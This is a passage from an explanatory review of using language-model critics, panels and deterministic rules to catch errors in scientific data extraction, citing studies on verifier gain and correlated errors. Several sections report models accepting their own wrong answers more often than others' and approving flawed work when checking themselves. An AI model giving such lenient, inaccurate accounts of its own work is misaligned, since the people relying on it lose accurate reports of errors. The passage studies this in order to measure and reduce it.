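| 50% | 70% | 90% |
| 80% | 90% | 97% |

If a critic already accepts most errors, the share it accepts can't rise much, so a large odds ratio can mean a small change in that share.

Some of the effect is a general preference for the model's own answers, right or wrong. In a further sample of 1,200 answers, half of them correct, the models accepted their own correct answers about 10 points more often than other models' correct answers. The gap was about 18 points for wrong answers. The preference was about 7 points stronger for wrong answers than for correct ones, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 12. Across models, this difference ranged from 26 points stronger for Gemma 4 to 7 points weaker for Phi-4.

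The 71% rate can't be assumed to hold for text extraction. In one part of the study, the models' first answers were right only about 41% of the time, and false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on ordinary images than on medical ones. A strong model reading a clear table has a much easier task. The models' preference for their own errors is more likely to carry over, because it appeared in all six models and doesn't depend on how lenient each one was. Jin and colleagues did not establish its cause, which could be shared blind spots, a familiar style of answer or something else.

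### Looking again without seeing the answer

A critic that can't see the proposed answer can't be swayed by it, but it may still make the same error. Jin and colleagues had models answer the question again in a fresh context, without the first answer. When the first answer was wrong, the new one repeated the error or was compatible with it in 79.0% of cases. In a stricter rescoring of 1,503 wrong answers, the new answer repeated the error in 75.7% of cases, contained a different or unclear error in 16.0% and was correct in 8.3%.

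Agreement between two attempts by the same model was a poor test. Accepting an answer whenever a second attempt matched it let through about 90% of the errors, more than asking the model directly whether the answer was correct.

Some of the models' verdicts also depended little on the evidence. When Jin and colleagues swapped the image for a similar one, the models still accepted 66.4% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 70.4% of the right ones. In another test, they gave Phi-4 two competing answers to the same question, one at a time, and it accepted both in 187 of 255 cases. Where the answers were simply yes and no, it accepted both in 63 of 68.

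Extra information helped only when it was enough to decide the claim. In a test with 40 images, five models judged claims about whether a marked box lay left or right of the centre, or above or below it. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts with no extra information and in 44% when given the box's position on the wrong axis. Giving its position on the relevant axis clearly improved the result, but only to 57%, even though the prompt then contained the number needed to decide the claim.

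### Turning the check into a narrower question

Jin and colleagues used these results to design MirageCheck, which rechecks answers that a model has accepted. All its steps use the same model.

1. In a fresh context, the model answers the original question again without seeing the accepted answer. This produces a rival answer.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what would distinguish them.
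3. In the Measure step, a new session sees the image and that question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model receives the recorded observation and both answers in random order, without knowing which one is under review, and chooses the one that the observation supports.
5. The accepted answer stays accepted only if the model chooses it.

In the rat example, suppose the record gives 61% for fasted rats and a new extraction gives 42%. The Contrast step might produce the question of which percentage appears in the row for fasted rats. The Measure step would then read that row without being given either figure. The rival answer is used only to decide what to look up and doesn't count as a vote.

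The table compares three checks on PMC-VQA, one of the five datasets.

| Check | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the model whether its answer is correct | 72.5% | 14.8% |
| Also require a new answer to agree | 64.9% | 18.7% |
| MirageCheck | 40.3% | 31.4% |

In the per-model results across all five datasets, false acceptance was about 45% with MirageCheck and 71% with the direct question. Another summary in the paper gives 39.5% for MirageCheck. Balanced accuracy rose from about 55% to 60%, which implies that false rejection rose from about 19% to 36%. MirageCheck is a better check than the direct question but still a weak one, and it needs about nine model calls per answer.

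In a test on a subset of one dataset, removing the Contrast step increased false acceptance the most, from 53% to 72%. Including the two competing answers in the Measure step's input raised it by 3 points in a similar test. These results suggest that the benefit comes from asking a specific question and hiding the proposed answers from the step that reads the evidence.

The same idea could work for a value in a document, although this needs testing. It would not find omissions.

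A bad check does more harm if the pipeline sends its verdicts back to the extractor. Jin and colleagues ran five rounds in which a model answered, judged its answer and used the verdict to answer again. With ordinary verdicts, average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. With MirageCheck it stayed at 41.3%, so the better check prevented the loss but didn't improve accuracy. In each new round, the researchers prompted the model for a corrected answer even when the verdict was favourable, which may explain part of the fall.

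### What a check adds to accuracy

Leniency towards a model's own errors matters only as far as it changes the final dataset. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define a measure for this called verifier gain:

verifier gain = precision of the accepted answers − accuracy of the solver

The solver is the model that answers, like the extractor in a pipeline. If it is right with probability a, and the verifier accepts a share T of the correct answers and a share F of the wrong ones, then

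precision = aT / (aT + (1 − a)F).

When T equals F, the precision is a and the gain is zero, because the verifier accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate. If an extractor is right 90% of the time and its critic accepts 96% of the correct records, the gain is 4.5 points when the critic accepts 50% of the wrong records, 2.5 points when it accepts 70% and 0.6 points when it accepts 90%. If the critic accepted 50% of other models' errors but 90% of the extractor's own, a builder who measured it on other models' errors would expect more than seven times the actual gain.

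Verifier gain also predicts how much retrying improves accuracy. If the solver keeps answering until the verifier accepts, the accuracy of the final answers approaches the verifier's precision. Lu and colleagues tested 144 pairings of solver and verifier, with up to ten attempts per problem, and found that the predictions matched the measured improvement well.

The full study covers 37 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families, on nine benchmarks. Models gained least from verifying their own answers, somewhat more from verifying answers by other models in the same family, and most from verifying answers by models in other families. More accurate solvers were no better at improving themselves.

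One reason is that better solvers accepted more of the wrong answers that they or closely related models had given. Lu and colleagues also found that verifiers accepted more of a solver's wrong answers when its solutions were more similar to their own in wording and content.

Another reason, Lu and colleagues suggest, is that newer models already check their work while solving. They found phrases such as "let me check" and "wait" in 96% of solver outputs from Qwen3 and 73% of those from DeepSeek, but in only 1% to 2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Qwen3 and DeepSeek were also the families that gained almost nothing from a separate self-check. If a model has already caught the mistakes it can recognise, another pass will find little.

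This explanation is plausible, but the evidence is a pattern across four model families, and a model that writes "wait" doesn't necessarily go on to make a useful check. There is some support from reasoning training, which made the Qwen models better at solving problems but also made them accept more of their own errors and gain less from checking their work.

Some of the difference arises because verifier gain can't exceed the solver's error rate, so a model that is right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points from checking itself. Its average gain across families includes gains from checking weaker solvers, which have more errors to remove. This ceiling doesn't affect how often a model accepts wrong answers, so the higher rate for its own answers is stronger evidence that self-checking is weak.

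Gains also depended on the task. They were largest in mathematics and logic puzzles, where checking a solution can be much quicker than finding one, as with a completed Sudoku. They were small for factual questions, where a verifier needs the same knowledge as the solver. Extraction probably falls in between. If a record quotes a sentence containing its value, a critic can easily compare the two. But to decide whether a table column refers to fasted or fed rats, the critic has to do the same reading as the extractor.

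### Asking the same model several times

A pipeline can also run the extractor repeatedly and keep the values that recur. This works well against random errors but fails when the model makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose half of an extractor's errors recur on every run and the other half recur on 20% of runs. The average error then has a 60% chance of recurring on a given run. A builder who treated the runs as independent would expect 0.6³, or 22%, of the errors to recur in all of the next three runs. The actual figure is just over 50%, because half the errors recur every time. After ten more runs it would still be about 50%, whereas the builder's calculation would predict less than 1%.

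Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They asked models trivia and science questions and counted a wrong answer as self-consistent if 15 further random samples all matched its meaning. As models got larger, errors that varied between samples became much rarer, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly.

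They then tested several ways of detecting errors and scored each by the probability that it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a correct one, where random guessing would score 0.5. The ranges cover four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two sets of questions.

| Method | Errors that vary | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Measure how much repeated answers differ | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
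| Ask the model whether its answer is true | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |

Repeated sampling misses self-consistent errors partly by definition, since these are the errors that don't vary between samples. The score can even fall below chance, because correct answers sometimes vary and so look less reliable than these errors. Asking the model about its answer worked better on self-consistent errors, though not as well as on errors that vary. A direct question can therefore help catch errors that repeated sampling misses, even with the same model.

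Other models often don't share a model's self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made a self-consistent error.

Elhuyar, the system for tungsten data, repeats the extraction instead of using a critic. Jacobson and colleagues call this method iterative consensus scoring. In the pilot, each value's score was the number of runs, out of ten, that produced it. The system dropped values that scored below 3. It would normally send values that scored 3 to 5 to a person and accept those with higher scores without a check. Of the 14 values it kept, 12 scored above 5.

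If the extractor invents a particular value in 5% of runs, and the runs are independent, the value has only about a 1% chance of reaching the threshold of three runs in ten. A correct value that the extractor finds in 30% of runs has a 38% chance of falling below that threshold and being lost. A wrong value that appears in every run scores 10, and the system would accept it without a human check.

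Instructions can also produce perfect agreement. The pilot's prompt included an instruction to record the midpoint when a paper gave a range. All ten runs follow that rule, so a midpoint that nobody measured could score 10 out of 10. Any mistake in a schema or definition could likewise be repeated in every run and get a perfect score.

The pilot's 14 values are too few to show how often the system repeats the same error across runs. Jacobson and colleagues also tested it on short papers that a language model wrote about fictional materials. The system extracted the data correctly every time when it kept only values that appeared in all four runs. But invented papers may lack the awkward tables and inconsistent labels that cause repeated errors.

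### Stronger models checking themselves

Stronger models don't all show the same pattern. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 200 solutions to recent olympiad-level mathematics problems from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Experts spent more than 500 hours judging the 1,860 steps and marked 780 wrong. Each of the three models then graded every step, including those in its own solutions.

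Gemini 2.5 Pro caught a smaller share of the wrong steps in its own solutions than in the other models' solutions. But GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, not on its own. Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, so its result isn't clear evidence that it favoured itself. Claude Sonnet 4 approved most steps from all three models, so it found few errors except in its own weaker solutions. Jin and colleagues avoid this problem by adjusting for how easy each model's errors are to accept.

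Pandit and colleagues also found that the models usually judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had written correctly. The researchers take this as a sign that checking is easier than solving. But the comparison favors the checker, because a critic that approved every step would match the solver's score without catching any errors.

Giving a model more time to reason improved its grading more than taking a majority vote did. Pandit and colleagues scored graders by a version of F1 that is high only when a grader does well on both correct and wrong steps. The open model gpt-oss-20B scored about 60 at its lowest reasoning setting and 71 at its highest. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 runs at the lowest setting made no meaningful difference. A builder who has enough compute for several checks by the same model may do better with one longer check.

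More recent studies disagree about whether models favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every model that ranked a set of medical answers placed its own higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 positions on average. Claude Opus 5 placed its own answers 0.97 positions higher, although the panel as a whole also ranked them first. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) found no such preference in gpt-oss-120b, whose scores for its own summaries were within 1.5 points of the average from three other judges.

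Whether a model favours its own work can also depend on what it is scoring. *AgentJudgeBench* (2026) compares models' scores for an agent's use of tools with scores computed by a program. GPT-5.4 showed no overall bias towards its own work. But when it scored whether the tool calls were in the right sequence, it overrated itself by 0.172 and other models by at most 0.008. A critic could similarly judge most fields in a record fairly but overlook its own mistakes in one, and an average over all fields would hide this.

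A model that prefers its own answer isn't necessarily accepting an error, because that answer may be correct. The closest evidence on errors from recent frontier models comes from Luo and colleagues' study of agents that type commands into a computer. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each got 49.2% of tasks right on the first complete attempt. When checking their own work, GPT-5.5 caught 49.6% of its wrong attempts and Opus 4.8 caught 57.8%.

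Of the attempts that passed these checks, 64.2% of GPT-5.5's and 67.3% of Opus 4.8's were right. The verifier gains were about 15 and 18 points, so self-checking was useful for agents that could run programs. However, Luo and colleagues didn't have the two models check each other's attempts, so we can't tell from the catch rates whether either model was more lenient towards its own mistakes.

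## What a different model or a panel adds

Builders often give the critic role to a model from another developer, or to several models that vote, hoping they won't make the same mistakes as the extractor. Software engineers tested the same idea with human programmers forty years ago.

### Programs written separately

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification, without talking to one another, to make software more reliable. The versions run at once, and the system uses the output that most of them produce. The method works best if the versions fail independently, because two of them will then rarely fail on the same input.

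Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, then ran on a million more. Twenty-three of the programs were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 tests, and eight failed together on two tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that if the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, there would have been about 127 tests on which at least two programs failed.

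About half of the faults appeared in more than one program. For example, three points in a straight line can form an angle of 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer checked for only one of these. The programmers had varied backgrounds, and the shared faults Knight and Leveson examined all appeared at both universities. Some parts of the problem were probably easier to get wrong than others. An ambiguous table heading may likewise be easy for any model to misread.

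The experiment covered one small program. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version systems may be less reliable than predicted by assuming that versions fail independently. They did not conclude that the method is useless. Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI. They used 23 models in five coding tools to write the program in three languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed on 429 of the million tests in the main run, compared with 115 expected if they failed independently. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake when checking whether three points fit inside a circle. They used the circle that passes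 through all three points, which isn't always the smallest one that contains them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one program that failed 10,469 times. Without it, the average for a single program would be about 173. Voting can't remove an error that most members make, and at least two members of each of the worst groups of three, which failed 419 times each, probably shared the circle mistake.

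### How often different models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of shared mistakes among language models. It covers more than 350 models, most of them tested on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. For the questions that both models in a pair got wrong, Kim and colleagues counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

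| Leaderboard | Models | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 42% | 13% |

Random choice is a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more tempting than others and people would cluster on them too. The figures also don't show how often both models are wrong. They still matter for a pipeline, because if an extractor takes a number from the neighbouring row of a table, that number is a tempting wrong option for the critic too.

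Models from the same company made the same mistakes more often, as did models with the same architecture. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even across companies. On Helm, pairs from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. Raising one model's accuracy by a standard deviation, with the other at average accuracy, increased this agreement by about 5 points. Two leading models from rival companies may therefore be less independent than they appear.

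Lower correlation between two models' errors doesn't always mean that fewer errors get past both. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) had pairs of open models judge the same true and false claims. They read each model's judgement from its internal activity with a simple classifier called a probe. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors fell from 0.36 for models from the same family to 0.26 for models from different families, but the rate at which both accepted a false claim fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, the correlation also fell across families, but joint acceptance rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

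Making one of two critics more accurate can reduce the errors they both miss by more than making the critics less similar. Suppose two critics each accept 25% of wrong records and their misses have a correlation of 0.36. Both will accept 13.0% of the wrong records. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 11.1%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but replacing one critic with another that accepts only 15% of wrong records reduces it to 9.3%.

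Joint acceptance ranged from 0.5% to 29% across the pairs, a much wider spread than the gap between the same-family and cross-family averages. A builder would learn more from testing a particular pair than from checking who developed the models.

These results seem to conflict with those of Lu and colleagues, whose verifiers improved accuracy most when they checked answers from other model families. But the tasks differ. Lu and colleagues' verifiers checked model-generated answers, so a preference for their own or related answers could affect their judgments. In Gorbett and colleagues' study, both models judged fixed claims that neither had written.

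### One review from each of two models

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compares same-model and cross-model critics more directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, 150 in total. Opus and three outside models reviewed them in 900 sessions under ten conditions. A program matched the reviewers' findings to the planted errors by location and keywords.

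The table gives average results per session for seven conditions. In the last four rows, the reviewer sees only the work, not the request that produced it.

| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, in the session that wrote the work | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Opus, second pass in that session | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Opus, new session with the original request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
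| Opus, new session | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |

A fresh context alone gave no significant gain. F1 was 1.5 points higher in a new session than in the original one, but the reviewer in the new session also didn't see the request. Opus scored lower in a new session that included the request. Only a second pass in the original session differed significantly from the new session without the request. It scored worse, and mostly produced more false alarms.

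No single outside review was significantly better than the same-model review in a new session. Using a different model had a clearer benefit in pairs of reviews, where an error counted as found if either review found it. One Opus review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two Opus reviews found 64 (42.7%), a difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 7 to 22).

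GPT-5.4 may be a better reviewer than Opus. Its review in this comparison found 64 errors, as many as the two Opus reviews together. On the 29 pieces of work for which no GPT-5.4 session failed, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference that is not statistically significant. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of using a different model from the benefit of using a stronger one.

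The models found partly different errors. In the main comparison, 35 errors appeared in both reviews, 21 only in Opus's and 29 only in GPT-5.4's. Two Opus sessions shared about 52% of their findings on average, while an Opus session and an outside session shared 37% to 46%. Some of this gap may arise because the models find different numbers of errors.

The numbers warrant caution for several reasons. Song is the only author and also wrote the earlier papers that supplied the same-model reviews. After an audit of the records, Song excluded 14 failed calls and one entire same-model run, because 92% of that run's findings appeared word for word in the script that created its files. The remaining same-model records have no raw model output to check them against.

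The matching program could also have favoured the outside model, because it looked for Korean keywords and 20 of the 30 Opus reviews in the main comparison were in English. Nobody checked its matches by hand. The same-model runs also varied a lot, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors. But every mixed pair across the runs found at least 44.7% of the errors, and no pair of Opus reviews found more than 42.7%, so the mixed pairs' advantage doesn't depend on which runs are compared.

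Whether the result applies to extraction depends on the type of work and the type of error. On code, Opus did better than the outside models, with an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2% for the best GPT-5.4 condition. On tutorials, all six outside-model conditions (30% to 42%) beat all four same-model conditions (17% to 25%). Checking a record against a paper is probably closer to reviewing a tutorial. But outside models were little better at finding missing content. GPT-5.4 found 21% of the planted omissions when it had the request, and Opus found 19% in a new session. Using a different model as the critic is therefore unlikely to fix the weakness on omissions that Fox and colleagues measured.

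Song also used deliberate errors, which can't show whether a model is lenient towards mistakes it makes naturally. Jin and colleagues found strong leniency of that kind in small models, so an outside critic could be more valuable than these results suggest.

### When a weaker outside critic does worse

A critic that uses a different model from the extractor has to catch more of the extractor's errors than the extractor's own model would, without rejecting too many correct records. Using a different model helps the critic catch errors, but a weak model can still miss too many errors and reject too many correct records.

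Jin and colleagues' results suggest how much weaker an outside critic can be and still catch more of the extractor's errors than the extractor's own model would. If the extractor's model accepts 40% of other models' errors, then at 2.32 times the odds, the smallest increase among their six models, it would accept 61% of its own. An outside model that accepts 50% of errors is a worse critic in general but a better one for this extractor. One that accepts 75% is worse for this extractor too, despite its independence.

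The next table applies invented rates to 1,000 records, of which 900 are correct.

| Critic | Accepts wrong records | Rejects correct records | Correct records kept | Wrong records kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extractor's own model | 60% | 4% | 864 | 60 | 93.5% |
| Strong outside model | 40% | 4% | 864 | 40 | 95.6% |
| Weak outside model, fairly independent | 50% | 15% | 765 | 50 | 93.9% |
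| Weak outside model, misses more | 75% | 15% | 765 | 75 | 91.1% |

Checking with the fairly independent weak model gives precision 0.4 points higher than checking with the extractor's own model, but discards 99 more correct records. The weak model that misses more errors is worse on every measure.

A weak critic may reject many correct records because it would have answered differently. Kim and colleagues saw this when they used one model's answers as the answer key for others. The model used as the judge overrated less accurate models, because it marked shared mistakes as correct, and underrated more accurate ones, because it marked their right answers wrong wherever it had made a mistake. A small model that checks a stronger extractor can be expected to underrate it in the same way, at least when it relies on its own answer rather than on the source.

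Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight reviewer in Song's experiment, found 23.9% of the errors, while Opus, given the same prompt in a new session, found 27.1%. A slightly larger share of Gemini's findings were correct. The difference in F1 was not significant, so the experiment shows no benefit from using Gemini but doesn't establish that it was worse.

An outside critic can also raise false alarms because of gaps in its own knowledge. By a rough keyword count, these made up about 9% of the outside models' false alarms, and most were claims that features or tools associated with Opus did not exist. A critic in a pharmacology pipeline might similarly reject a compound that is newer than its training data, so its prompt should tell it to check the record against the paper.

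A builder can also keep the same-model critic and add the fairly independent weak model from the table, accepting a record only if both approve. If the correlation between their misses is 0.4, about 40 wrong records survive, as few as with the strong outside model. But if their false alarms are unrelated, only 734 correct records survive. Song's 56.7% leaves out this kind of loss, because it counts the errors that either review found but not the two reviews' combined false alarms.

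### How many votes a panel is worth

With three or more critics, a builder can take a vote. The effective number of votes measures how much information the panel provides. If k votes have the same variance v, and each pair has a correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

v(1 + (k − 1)ρ) / k.

The average of n independent votes has a variance of v/n. Setting the two equal gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

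Every vote counts in full when the correlation ρ is 0, and the whole panel is worth one vote when ρ is 1. For any positive ρ, the effective number of votes, n, approaches 1/ρ as the panel grows, and adding critics can't raise it above that limit.

| Correlation between errors | 3 critics | 5 critics | 9 critics | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
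| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |

Eight votes with a correlation of 0.53 are equivalent to 1.7 independent votes. The 0.53 comes from *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026), in which one small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, answered each of about 25,000 mathematics questions eight times and a rule-based program checked the answers. The correlation is between the program's errors on the eight answers to one question. The program often made the same error on all eight, probably in part because the answers tended to have the same format, such as a fraction or a square root. The 0.53 illustrates the formula, but it wasn't measured on a panel of models, so estimates for a panel of critics have to come from other studies.

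*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) estimates how many independent votes a panel of models is worth. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth 2.18 independent ones. Five judges were already worth 1.96.

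Agreement among the nine models was much weaker evidence of a correct verdict than it seemed. Unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time, while Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same error rates would have been wrong in about 0.02% of unanimous cases. Models from the same family were only slightly more correlated than models from different families, and the most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.46.

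| Dataset | Panel of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

The panel was not meaningfully better than the best judge, but a builder needs labelled data to know which judge is best. On MNLI, the average judge was right 67.5% of the time, so the panel beat a judge picked at random by 4.5 points on average. A panel is therefore a reasonable hedge only for someone who can't test the models. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar result for juries that take the median of several scores, none of which clearly beat the best single judge on any of seven datasets.

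Ambiguity explains part of the correlation between judges in Kohli's data, since people also disagree about many of the items. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent votes. Checking a number against a sentence is even less ambiguous, so the correlation may be lower on that task.

Adding many more models to the panel makes little difference. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, tested 32 judges on three sets of similar items and found them worth 1.97 to 2.23 votes by the same measure. Choosing members for their differences helped slightly. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two strong but redundant models with less accurate ones raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. The researchers used labelled answers to choose the replacements.

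The effective number of votes is an average over all items, so it can understate the value of a critic that helps on only a few. *Blind to the Pivotal Vote* (2026) makes this argument about close votes, where one extra ballot can change the result. For example, a critic that agrees with the others on nearly everything but can read graphs might add little to the average and still catch errors that the other critics can't.

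### Errors that every model makes

No vote can reject a wrong record that every critic accepts. The correlation between pairs of critics doesn't determine how often this happens. Suppose each of three critics misses half of the errors, and the misses of any two are uncorrelated. In the first case, all three miss the same 25% of the errors, and each critic alone misses a different 25%. In the second, each pair misses a different 25% that the third critic catches, and all three catch the remaining 25%. Every pair has the same statistics in both cases, but 25% of the errors get past all three critics in the first case and none do in the second.

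In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Josef Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to measure how often they all fail on the same problem. All 67 were wrong on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems (5.2%), so any method that picks one of the models' answers can score at most 94.8% on these problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted that they would all fail on only 2.1%.

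Chen compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of 79 graduate-level science questions. All the models were wrong on ten of the open-ended versions (12.7%) but on none of the multiple-choice ones, where some models may get a hard question right by guessing. The open-ended result is the better guide for an extractor, which writes its own values, but a critic that only answers yes or no is closer to multiple choice. The counts of 17 and 10 are small, so the true rates could be anywhere from about half to nearly twice the observed ones.

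Chen also found that weaker models can make a majority vote less accurate. He formed every group of three from 15 models and compared each group's majority vote with its best member. On a hard set of questions, the vote was on average 10 points less accurate than the best member. Groups did better when their members were about equally good. On one benchmark, a vote among three such models was on average 2.7 points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best of the three. On a mathematics benchmark, the gain was about 2 points and not significant.

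Averaging numerical answers has the same limit. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) had 15 open models estimate quantities that nobody could be expected to know exactly. Averaging the estimates of 30 agents running the same model reduced the error by a median of only 1.7%, because the model tended to be wrong by a similar amount each time. If each model's estimates had been scattered evenly around the truth, the error would have fallen by 74% to 79%.

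Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with teams that each used only one of those models, but no mixture was significantly better than the best model's team. When agents using the same model discussed their answers for three rounds, their disagreement fell by 93%, but the error they shared was almost unchanged. Critics that agree after a discussion may therefore be no more accurate than they were before it.

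These were estimates from memory, and an extractor with a paper in front of it should be far more accurate.

### Giving the panel better evidence

Giving a panel more evidence can help more than adding members. *JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) had three small models from different developers judge factual claims, some of which contained a changed number or name. Without a source, all three models accepted a claim with a false number about 3 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For false names, the ratio was about 18. The correlations were similar for numbers and names, at 0.40 and 0.37, so the ratio for names is probably larger because each model missed fewer false names, not because the problem is more serious.

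When Zhou and Lin then gave the same three models a trusted reference for each claim, none of the false claims got past all three. The same happened with a set of scientific claims and evidence that differed more in wording.

They also tested having the panel recheck only the claims that a majority accepted without a source, which takes less computation and can catch unanimous mistakes. When the references came from a simple search instead of a trusted set, the panel still accepted fewer false claims, but it also rejected more true ones because the search didn't always find the right passage.

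A critic that relies on its own knowledge therefore has the most to gain from seeing the paper. Many extraction critics can already see it, and the errors that remain may be harder to catch. The references in the main test stated the relevant fact almost word for word, but an extraction critic may have to work out which rats a column of figures describes. Access to the source also doesn't make errors independent, as Vivekanantha and colleagues found with two extractors on the knee-surgery studies.

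## Checks that do not rest on a model's opinion

A critic has to read and judge the evidence, whichever model it runs on, so it can misread a table just as the extractor did. A deterministic check is a test in ordinary code, such as searching the source for a quotation. It returns the same result every time and isn't biased toward the extractor's answers, but it can test only what someone has written as a rule.

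Suppose the rat paper contains the sentence "Oral absorption was 42% in fasted rats and 61% in fed rats." The extractor mistakenly records 61% for fasted rats and copies this sentence as evidence. Many deterministic checks would pass this record because the quotation is genuine and contains the number.

### Schemas and ranges

A schema test checks that every required field is present, holds the right type of data and uses an allowed entry where the schema lists them. A range test checks that a number lies between fixed limits, so a test with limits of 0 and 100 would reject 610%. The rat record passes both tests because 61 is a number between those limits, and "percent", "rat" and "fasted" are all allowed entries.

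In *A Registry-Bound LLM Pipeline for Evidence-Grounded Trait Extraction*, Wang (2026) applies these tests to 39 traits across about 410,000 species. Most of the traits have a list of allowed values or a numerical range. A minimum temperature, for example, has to lie between −10 and 30 °C. The tests rejected only 0.14% of the roughly 6.8 million values the model proposed. Wang suggests that tight lists had already steered the model towards allowed values. The low rejection rate is therefore weak evidence of accuracy, since a model can pick the wrong entry from a list.

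Rules can also cover relations between fields. In *LitXBench* (2026), a benchmark for extracting experiments from papers, models write their records as code. The code raises an error if, for instance, two materials have the same name, and the error message shows the model which line is faulty before its next attempt. *An autonomous living database for perovskite photovoltaics* (2026) describes a similar loop with up to three retries. Retrying corrects the form of a record, but the model may still fill an empty required field with a guess.

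*On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation* (2026) also points out that nothing checks a property the schema never declares. If the schema has no field for feeding state, every record can pass without including it.

### Units and physical consistency

A dimensional test checks that the units in an equation fit together. Many equations for creep, the slow deformation of a material under load, contain the factor exp(−Q/RT), where Q is an energy per mole, R is the gas constant and T is the temperature. Q/RT must have no unit, so the test catches a Q in megapascals. If the extractor records 300 kJ/mol as 300 J/mol, the test misses the error because both are energies per mole. At 900 K, that error changes Q/RT from about 40 to about 0.04.

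Comparing the equation with the paper's own measurements would expose the mistake. Wu, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Based Autonomous Agents for Material Creep Database Construction*, included such a comparison in their pipeline. An agent takes the equation and its constants from the text, and separately reads the data points off the plotted curve. The pipeline then measures how well the equation predicts the points:

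R² = 1 − (sum of squared gaps between points and prediction) / (sum of squared gaps between points and their mean).

The rule requires a fit score above 0.9, where 1 is a perfect fit. The agent processed 243 papers and built 353 pairs of equations and curves.

The text and the figure provide separate evidence, so a mistake in reading either one will often spoil the fit. But if the agent takes both the constants and the curve from the wrong alloy, they will still match. The rule also excludes correctly extracted curves that the paper's own equation fits badly, so anyone who used the database to judge creep equations would overestimate how well they work.

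*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) gives a more detailed example of rules applied after extraction. Experiments that search for dark matter without finding it publish curves showing how strong its interactions could still be. The paper's pipeline can read each curve in several ways, such as from the text or the figure, and code then compares the results.

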